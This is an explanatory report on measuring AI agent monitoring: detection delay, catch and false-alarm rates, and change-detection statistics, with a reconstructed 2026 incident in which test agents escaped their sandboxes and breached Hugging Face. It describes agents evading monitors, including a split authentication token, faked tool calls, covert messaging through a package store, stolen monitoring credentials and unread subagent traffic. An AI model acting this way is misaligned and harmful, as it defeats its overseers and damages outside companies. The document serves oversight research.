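# How to Measure Whether an AI Agent Monitoring System Works

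## How AI agents are monitored and what is counted

An AI agent is a language model that operates other software. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. This loop can last minutes or days. Agents edit files, search the web, run experiments and hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. The companies that build the most capable models also use them internally to write code and to train and test other models, often with access to systems that customers cannot reach.

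An agent monitoring system looks for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour in this activity. It consists of automated monitors (usually AI models themselves), the people who review what the monitors flag, and the tools that let those people stop an agent. Whether such systems work became a pressing question in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A useful answer requires measuring how early a system alerts, how much harm it stops, how often it is wrong and how many people it needs. These numbers are easy to misread without knowing what information the monitor received and exactly what was counted.

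### What a monitor reads

The basic record is the transcript of one agent's run from start to finish. It contains the agent's instructions, each command the agent issued (a "tool call"), each output it received and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting (its "chain of thought").

Developers disagree about how much of an agent's activity a monitor should see. OpenAI's monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in a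 web page or file. As a result, the monitor loses some context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

There is evidence both for showing a monitor more of the agent's transcript and for showing it less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate (the share of harmful transcripts they flag) from 52% to 80%. Anthropic got worse results on its own test set when it added the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Differences between the test sets probably explain much of this. Anthropic's contained "overeager" actions, where an agent oversteps while honestly trying to help, so a monitor has no hostile reasoning to find in those runs.

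Transcripts can also be incomplete or false. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident, estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and found signs in roughly 7% of those they reviewed that agents had used techniques for faking tool calls. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. These accounts appear to conflict, though they may concern different records.

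This is one reason to also collect evidence from the infrastructure, which does not rely on the agent's transcript. Network logs show which machines contacted which, identity logs show who used which credential, and sensors on the machines can detect a process that gains powers it should not have. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to its own agents, on 19 July, came from "unusual identity-related API call activity", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An identity log shows that a credential was used oddly but not why, so somebody still has to trace the activity back to a particular run.

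### From action to shutdown

In one case that Anthropic adapts from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it might use. Suppose an agent does this inside a developer's network, where monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted.

First, a monitor has to read the run. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that a monitor reads, and it can have gaps for mundane reasons. METR spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found the monitors did not read traffic from outside Claude Code or any calls made by subagents. Changing a single environment variable (a setting in the agent's own workspace) also made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that a monitor was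 much less likely to read it. If a subagent had gone looking for the tokens, no monitor would have read its calls.

When a monitor reads a run, it flags it or lets it pass, usually based on a score. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor gives each transcript a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that it deserves a flag, and METR picks the threshold at which the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. A lower threshold would catch more harmful runs but also flag more innocent ones. Because a monitor that flags every run catches every harmful one, a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

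A flag may still never reach a person. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a second automated stage filters, ranks and summarises the monitor's output, and a small team then reviews tens of cases a week. Because the team reviews so few cases, much depends on what the filter discards, and a monitor can flag most attacks even though few of them reach a reviewer. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to human review. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic acknowledges occasionally updating its filters without evaluating the effect on how much the system catches.

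The flag becomes an alert when it reaches somebody who can act on it. The reviewer reads the record, decides whether the search for tokens was legitimate, and closes the case or escalates it. People can get this wrong even with the evidence in hand, and in the following case a better monitor would not have helped. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. OpenAI now reports that responders traced the scanning to the right evaluation and that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

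The last step is to end the agent's workload. OpenAI now lets the staff it pages end the relevant experiments, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the flag was false. It is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. A workload counts as terminated only once somebody has checked that it is gone, because an agent that has been ordered to stop may have started other processes or shared its credentials with other agents.

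### Before the action or after it

The sequence above is offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after it has taken them. If an agent deletes a database with one command, offline monitoring can only speed up the recovery. It prevents harm that takes many steps when a person intervenes partway through. The search for tokens is an example, since most of the damage would come later, when the agent used the tokens it found.

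Blocking monitoring reviews an action before it runs, so it can stop even the first harmful step. Claude Code's auto mode does this for actions such as shell commands, web requests and new subagents. File reads and searches run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. The review starts with a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower second review with written reasoning. Anthropic reports that the second review cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions let through from 6.6% to 17%.

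A blocked agent receives the refusal and may look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and consults the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, whereas an offline false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

Reviewing actions before they run delays them and can miss misbehaviour spread across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions failed when a scanner spotted an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at run time, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, though the sequence plainly was not. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole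 run as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user. This monitor falls between the two types because it reviews actions after they happen but can pause the session before further ones. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of it, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. It gives no rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

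### The four outcomes

Whatever the design, each item a monitor judges ends up in one of four boxes.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful transcript** | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| **Harmless transcript** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

The catch rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the number of true positives divided by the number of harmful transcripts the monitor read (the top row). The remainder is the miss rate, or false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless transcripts the monitor read (the bottom row). Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is calculated from the left-hand column, so it uses counts from both rows.

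Developers can count true and false positives by reviewing what the system flags. False negatives are harder to count because they look the same in the logs as true negatives, since the system flags neither. Developers therefore estimate the catch rate with planted tests, inserting harmful-looking transcripts or actions to see whether the system responds. GovAI warns that the result is informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, but GovAI argues that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

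### Rates need a unit and a denominator

Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of tool calls wrongly blocked, measured on 10,000 real calls by its employees, which means about 40 wrongful blocks. METR's 5% is a share of whole runs. A run contains many calls, so the two rates can't be compared directly, even though the first is more than ten times lower. If a session makes 100 calls, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. At 500 calls it is about 87%. Real errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower both of these probabilities.

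The 17% miss rate has a different denominator, the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. That is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The first filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain it. The same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, which is a more precise estimate but comes from a more artificial test.

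Coverage figures have the same problem, because near-complete coverage of one category of traffic doesn't show how well the others are covered. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. Both can be true because OpenAI had concentrated that monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads.

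A denominator can also consist entirely of runs already known to contain misconduct. After the incident, OpenAI ran "auto-review", a blocking monitor from its coding product, on a set of the runs involved. In preliminary experiments, it found that the monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is evidence about the catch rate, but not about how many harmless actions the monitor would flag on an ordinary day. Küsters makes a related point in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that detecting misconduct in one run is not the same as raising a usable alert across millions of runs.

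### An invented example

The following figures are for an invented company and serve as a fixed example for calculating the quantities that matter. The unit is the transcript and the period is one day.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Transcripts the monitor reads | 200,000 a day |
| Harmful transcripts among them | 2 a day |
| Catch rate | 90% of harmful transcripts |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% of harmless transcripts |
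| Flags that go to a person | All of them |
| Time to review one flag | 15 minutes |

This example has no filter between the monitor and the reviewers, so every flag becomes an alert. The 200,000 excludes activity that the monitor never reads.

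## Measuring the time from anomaly to alert to shutdown

An alert can arrive before the harm and still be too late, because someone has to read it, decide what to do and stop the agent. Seven timestamps are enough to show where the time went. The table lists them for an invented incident based on the search for access tokens described earlier. In this incident, an agent starts searching configuration files for credentials at 02:00 and uses one at 02:50 to copy customer records out of the company.

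| Timestamp | What it marks | Invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| First anomalous action | The earliest action that a reviewer with the full record judges unauthorised or dangerous | 02:00 |
| Flag | The monitor marks the activity | 02:10 |
| Alert | The flag reaches a person who can stop the agent | 02:25 |
| Harm | The first damaging effect occurs | 02:50 |
| Human decision | That person decides to stop the agent | 02:55 |
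| Stop order | The command to end the workload goes out | 02:55 |
| Verified termination | A check finds nothing from the workload still running | 03:05 |

Software can log the flag, the alert and the stop order as they happen. Investigators usually have to work out afterwards when the first anomalous action and the harm occurred, preferably from network and identity logs as well as the transcript. The clocks on these systems need to agree, since an error of a few minutes could make a stop order that came slightly too late appear to have come in time.

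Four intervals follow from the timestamps.

| Interval | Calculation | Invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Alert minus first anomalous action | 25 minutes |
| Response time | Verified termination minus alert | 40 minutes |
| Lead time | Harm minus alert | +25 minutes |
| Margin | Harm minus verified termination | −15 minutes |

The margin is the lead time minus the response time. Here, the alert came 25 minutes before the harm but the response took 40 minutes, so the margin was 25 − 40 = −15 minutes and the response came too late to prevent the harm.

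Breaking the intervals down further shows which delays to reduce. The monitor took 10 minutes to flag the search, the flag took 15 minutes to reach a person (perhaps because it sat in a review queue), the decision took 30 minutes and the shutdown took 10. Flagging the first search instantly would still have left the margin at −5 minutes, while halving the decision time would have brought it to zero.

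### Which event starts the clock

Suppose the agent in this incident first used a stolen token at 02:30. If the clock starts then instead of at the search, the detection delay is −5 minutes rather than 25. The lead time and margin stay the same because neither depends on when the misconduct began, so they are safer to compare when investigators disagree about the start.

In *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a test set of recorded coding-agent runs, reviewers with security backgrounds identified the first step at which each agent went rogue. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Real incidents are probably harder to label, because the researchers had models write each of these runs to go wrong at one particular step, whereas a real agent may drift into misconduct through several actions that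 each look defensible.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each harmful run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. It uses these labels to train a monitor that can let an action proceed, stop it or ask for clarification. Between the first visible risk and the violation, the monitor earns the most credit for asking and half as much for stopping. StepShield, by contrast, gives no credit for a flag in this period, because it counts every flag before the first rogue step as a false alarm.

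The event from which detection delay is measured matters for monitors designed to predict trouble. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. Those percentages match 36 of 38 violating runs and 4 of 34 safe ones, so the sample was probably small. This monitor's delay is negative if measured from the violation, but it could be zero or positive if measured from the first visible sign. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by logging the first occurrence of both events and saying which one its detection delay uses.

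Some published times start from an event unrelated to the misconduct. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. A bad action early in a long session could therefore go unreviewed for much longer.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for outside developers, warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. If the agent in the invented incident had scheduled the copying at 02:35 as a separate job, ending the agent at 02:45 would have produced a positive margin without preventing the copying. The last moment when stopping the agent would have prevented the harm is therefore worth logging, along with the time of the harm.

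### Minutes or agent actions

Response times are measured in minutes, but an agent does damage through its actions, and the number of actions per minute varies. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed a small, fast model fixing bugs in real code and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, an agent would take about 980 actions during the 25-minute detection delay in the invented incident. It would take only 25 if it waited a minute between actions, for instance for a person to approve each one. Modgil's figure comes from 65 intervals across five short runs, and he expects larger models to be slower.

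The choice of unit can also determine whether a monitor works at all. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs through a simple monitor whose score rose with each error and faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. With no time between actions, the score built up until the alarm was on almost permanently in all 20 runs. With a minute or more between actions, the score faded faster than errors could raise it, and the alarm never sounded. A second monitor, which reduced its score by a fixed amount per action instead of per second, raised the same alarms at every speed. The paper is a single-author preprint that has needed several corrections, but this result follows almost directly from how the two scores work.

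A third option is to report how much of the run had passed when the monitor stepped in. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for failing agents that stepped in after an average of 32% of the run on one dataset and 17% on another. On the second dataset, it caught every failing run, but only 16% of its flags were correct, no better than flagging runs at random. A monitor can only get that combination by flagging every run, so the 17% isn't evidence of better monitoring. The percentage also can't be calculated during an incident, because nobody yet knows how long the run will be.

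A useful report gives the delay in both minutes and agent actions, so that readers can judge whether staff can respond in time and how much the agent did in the meantime. It also gives the typical time between actions so that readers can convert one measure into the other.

### When many copies count as stopped

One task may run as hundreds of copies of an agent, and a single surviving copy with a valid token may be able to carry on the whole task. The most useful rule here is therefore the strictest, that the workload has ended only when every copy has stopped, no process or scheduled job the copies created is still running, and the credentials they held no longer work.

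The last copy can take far longer to stop than a typical one. Suppose each of 1,000 copies independently has a 99% chance of stopping within 10 minutes of the order. About ten will still be running at that point, and the chance that all 1,000 have stopped is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The median time to stop a copy would not show this delay, so it would be better to report when the first copy stopped, when the last one did, and how many were still running at fixed points in between.

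The list of copies should come from the system that launches workloads and from identity logs, because the monitor's own records would leave out every copy it wasn't tracking.

### What security teams already measure

Computer-security teams time similar intervals under other names. Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, which corresponds to detection delay. Dwell time, which is how long an intruder was inside a network before anyone noticed, covers much the same interval. Mean time to respond (MTTR) usually runs from discovery until the team has contained the intrusion, which is close to response time. But some teams measure only to the first human action, and others use MTTR for the time to repair or recover.

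Two recent figures for time to discovery differ by a factor of 13. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the security firm's 2025 investigations, gives a median dwell time of 14 days. IBM's 2026 survey found a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of average, since a few intrusions that last for years can pull a mean far above the median. The samples also differ. Mandiant counts cases it was called in to investigate, while IBM surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered an incident (Alston Privacy, 2026).

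Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant (2026) attributes to handling more intrusions in which the attacker had stayed hidden for a long time. The median could have risen even if defenders found each type of intruder as quickly as the year before. An AI developer's median could rise in the same way if its agents start doing longer tasks.

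Neither figure includes breaches that nobody has discovered.

### Why averages mislead

Monitors have the same problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how quickly detectors flag that a language model has started making things up, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models write. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

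An average delay can also make a monitor that flags too early look better than it is. One of the monitors in StepShield matched each step against 847 security patterns. It flagged 86% of rogue runs, on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, but it also flagged 78% of harmless runs. Most of its early flags were reactions to ordinary code, yet they count as negative delays and so lower the average.

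Planted tests allow a fairer calculation because testers know when each one began. Suppose a company runs ten tests for up to 60 minutes each. Five produce alerts, after 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. An unrelated outage ends two more after 15 minutes, before any alert. The other three run the full hour without an alert.

The mean delay of the five detected tests is 17 minutes. If a better monitor also caught one of the other three after 55 minutes, the mean would rise to about 23 minutes, and the company would look slower even though it had missed fewer tests. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tracks changes in long dialogues, keeps misses in the data by recording the alarm time as infinite when no alarm comes. An infinite value makes the mean useless, but the median still works as long as the monitor catches more than half of the cases.

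The two interrupted tests need different treatment because they might have led to alerts later. The company knows only that their delays were longer than 15 minutes, and statisticians call such observations censored. Dropping them wastes information, and counting them as misses assumes that no alert would have come. A survival curve includes each test for as long as it ran. The curve estimates the share of cases still undetected at each point in time, so it falls whenever an alert arrives. At each alert time, the standard method (the Kaplan–Meier estimator) takes the tests that were still running and undetected just before the alert, and multiplies the current share by the fraction of them that remain undetected.

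| Minutes | Tests still running and undetected | Alerts | Estimated share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 70% × 4/5 = 56% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 56% × 3/4 = 42% |

The number of tests still running drops from seven to five between 10 and 20 minutes because the outage ended two of them. The curve first falls below 50% at 40 minutes, so the estimated median delay is 40 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the detected tests alone. An estimated 42% of tests remain undetected after an hour, so the company should report the 90th percentile as "more than 60 minutes". With only ten tests, all of these estimates are very uncertain.

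The same method works for real incidents that are still open. If investigators have found a compromised account but not yet shut it down, the response time so far is a minimum. The method assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to detect, which is probably true of an outage. The assumption fails when a run ends because the agent has finished doing the damage, so that run belongs with the cases the monitor never caught. A median, a high percentile and the share never detected together summarize the results much better than a mean.

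### Fewer false alarms mean slower alerts

A monitor can alert sooner if it acts on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Quickest change detection is a branch of statistics that quantifies how much a given reduction in false alarms delays the alert. It treats the monitor's input as a series of observations that follow one pattern during normal work and another after some unknown moment. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change while rarely raising one before it.

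E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954 for industrial quality control, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts. CUSUM keeps a running score. For each observation, it adds the natural logarithm of how many times as likely that observation is after the change as before it, so the score falls when the observation is likelier before the change. The score resets to zero if it drops below zero, and the alarm goes off if it reaches a threshold.

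Suppose a monitor marks 5% of an agent's steps as suspicious during normal work and 38% once the agent is misbehaving. Each mark then adds ln(0.38/0.05), or about 2.03, to the score, and each unmarked step subtracts about 0.43. With a threshold of 9.2, five marks in a row trigger an alarm, while unmarked steps soon cancel out an occasional mark during normal work. While the agent is misbehaving, the score rises by an average of about 0.5 per step. This average is D, the information per step, measured in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

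A threshold of ln(m) keeps false alarms at least m steps apart on average. Since the score climbs by about D per step after the change, the delay for large m is roughly:

**delay ≈ ln(m) / D**

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to optimal when m is large (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024). He judged each method by its expected delay in the worst case, when the timing of the change and the observations before it are least favourable. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012).

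| Mean steps between false alarms (m) | Delay if D = 0.25 | Delay if D = 0.5 | Delay if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37 steps | 18 steps | 9 steps |
| 100,000 | 46 steps | 23 steps | 12 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 55 steps | 28 steps | 14 steps |

With D at 0.5, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about nine steps to the delay. Halving the information per step doubles the delay. Developers may therefore speed up alerts far more by giving the monitor better evidence, such as tool outputs it could not see before, than by accepting extra false alarms.

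The invented company from the previous section shows why m has to be large. If its runs average 100 steps, its monitor reads 20 million steps a day and, with m at 10,000, raises about 2,000 false alarms a day. Matching the company's false-positive rate of 0.1% per transcript requires an m of about 100,000, which gives a delay of 23 steps, or about 35 seconds at Modgil's pace of 1.53 seconds per action. For an agent that fast, gathering the evidence would take up very little of a 25-minute detection delay, though 23 actions may be enough to do damage.

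### Why agents may not fit the formula

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the observations are independent, that the patterns before and after the change are known, and that the change happens once and lasts. Agents can break all of these assumptions. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that relax them.

An agent's steps depend heavily on each other. If one harmless file has an alarming name, the monitor may mark every step that touches it, so five marks in a row would amount to only one piece of evidence. False alarms would then be more frequent than the formula predicts. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent observations in 1998, but his version requires knowing how likely each observation is given all the earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that monitoring language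 models needs this kind of formulation, and that their behaviour may keep shifting after the initial change.

The normal pattern also varies from one agent to another. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to agents that loop, lose track of their goal or receive corrupted data. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and moved it to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished failing runs from healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the second model fixed most of this. The single-author preprint studied task failures rather than deliberate misconduct, but its results suggest that developers should recheck a monitor's false alarms whenever they change the underlying model.

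Many runs are too short for evidence to build up. When at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, Dubey's monitor had a detection rate 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor that judged each step without memory. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was only 9 points. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure starting. StepShield's runs average fewer than 13 steps, so a delay of 18 steps would often mean no alert.

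Even when the change lasts, a real monitor may extract much less information than its inputs contain. Itkin calculated a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for his problem, but his best detectors took about ten times as long, even counting only the cases they caught. He estimates that their scores captured only about 22% of the available information. An agent trying to avoid detection could reduce the information further by spreading its misconduct thinly among ordinary actions. The formula is therefore best read as a rough lower limit on the delay.

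One way to handle dependent steps is to control false alarms per run instead of per step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns the scores from an existing monitor into a running test of whether an agent will fail its task. It records the highest score each successful run in a sample reaches, and sets the threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the sampled runs are independent and resemble future ones.

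Establishing a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data, though. By their formula, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of good runs will trigger an alarm, and 2,995 for the invented company's rate of 0.1%. A developer using the method to look for harmful conduct would need that many runs known to be harmless, and would probably need a new set after each major change to the agent.

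Average delay may also be the wrong target when the chance to prevent harm is brief. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may not suit a short-lived change if detecting it late is as bad as missing it. The probability of an alarm within a fixed window is then more relevant. This can be calculated from StepShield's results by multiplying the share of rogue runs each monitor flagged by the share of those flags that came zero to three steps after the agent went rogue. A monitor based on a language model flagged about 85% of all rogue runs within that window. The pattern-matching monitor flagged 86% of them at some point, but about 20% within the window.

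## Detection and shutdown times in the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives the times of many events to the minute, which is enough to calculate most of these intervals for a real incident. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. Agents found ways to make Artifactory contact outside sites for them, and they also used it to leave each other messages. The chronology below follows OpenAI's account, and all times are in UTC.

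| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first relay requests to outside hosts through Artifactory |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain an administrator token for Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts staff to scanning inside the research network |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff open a security incident while recovering Artifactory from an outage |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, through a rebuilt Artifactory |
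| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine first returns internal data to the agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an unidentified agent system broke in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises the alert that starts OpenAI's response |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active runs |

### The delay depends on the starting event

| Clock starts at | Time to the 19 July alert | Time to the start of shutdown |
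|---|---|---|
| First relayed request, 26 May | 53.7 days | 54.0 days |
| Administrator token, 26 June | 22.7 days | 22.9 days |
| Return to the internet, 8 July | 11.5 days | 11.7 days |
| First Hugging Face data, 11 July | 8.3 days | 8.5 days |

The longest delay is more than six times the shortest. The 54 days are how long agents had been misusing Artifactory, but the runs that attacked Hugging Face had not started in May. The count could also start on 20 April, 90 days before the alert, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, though a reviewer might not call that misconduct.

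For the runs in the July attack, I would measure the detection delay from the return to the internet on 8 July, because the sandboxes existed to prevent internet access. That gives a delay of 11.5 days. The harm occurred on 11 July, so the lead time is −8.3 days.

Even these figures make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the 19 July alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in affected its data. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the discovery would probably have depended on Hugging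 Face, which had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

### Earlier alerts that were correct

Anyone measuring the interval must also choose where it ends, because OpenAI had received alerts before 19 July. The 27 June alert came between 4 and 28 hours after the agents obtained the administrator token (OpenAI gives no time of day), and the on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders had even seen that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines.

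A correct alert was followed by a wrong decision. The alert's lead time was at least 13 days, measured to the first theft of Hugging Face data. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice and does not blame alarm fatigue, so the case is not evidence that false alarms had worn the staff down.

Stopping the run would have prevented some harm at OpenAI. On 29 June, more than a day after the alert, agents first ran their own code inside Artifactory, through a plugin they had installed. It is less clear whether stopping the run would have protected Hugging Face, because the July attack came from new runs that exploited a different flaw.

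OpenAI's handling of the next alert shows why ending one run may not be enough. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory with administrator powers. OpenAI took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. Staff had acted quickly, 5.4 days before the first theft from Hugging Face, but did not prevent it. A developer should therefore also record how long the same kind of misconduct takes to recur after a shutdown. In this case, it recurred within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

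OpenAI had also failed to share information internally. It writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Another team had noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May. If that observation counts as an alert, the delay between the first relayed request and detection was close to zero. Under the definition used here, it counts only if someone on that team could stop the run, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone could.

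### Harm after the alert

On 19 July, the agents kept working for the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

| Time | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents break out of a container and gain full control of the server beneath it |
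| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve one of the hacking challenges they had been set |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the theft of the secrets, so its lead time for that harm was positive. The shutdown began 2 hours and 54 minutes after the theft, so the margin was −2 hours and 54 minutes at best. The same alert came early enough to protect OpenAI's secrets but 8.3 days too late for Hugging Face. A single lead time for the whole incident would hide this difference, so it is better to calculate one for each serious harm.

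The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials might have been able to interfere with later alerts, though OpenAI doesn't report that any agent tried. A slow response can therefore weaken the monitoring that responders rely on.

OpenAI does not say how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes was spent reading the alert, investigating it and deciding what to do. The day of the week may have affected the response time. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. The probability of this is about 2% if alerts are independent and equally likely on any day. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to report weekend response times separately.

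### A shutdown in stages

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By the end of that day, at most 36 hours after the alert, OpenAI had blocked all new launches of ExploitGym.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of experimental models behind most of the attack had ended. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic, and shut that down too.

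The response time was 5.6 hours measured to the first attempt to stop a run, about four days to the reported shutdown of the model family, and about ten days to the last known checkpoint. The 23 July report was evidently incomplete.

Some of these steps were precautions. Hugging Face had already cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI doesn't say that the last checkpoint was doing anything dangerous. The most useful figure would be the time the last active ExploitGym run ended, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

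### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face found the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, it did so between 43 and 58 hours after its production machine first returned data to the agents. OpenAI's alert came 199 hours after the same event.

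Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agent spent the first part of that period preparing on other companies' systems. The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted 57 hours and 36 minutes, measured from the first returned data to the last recorded action.

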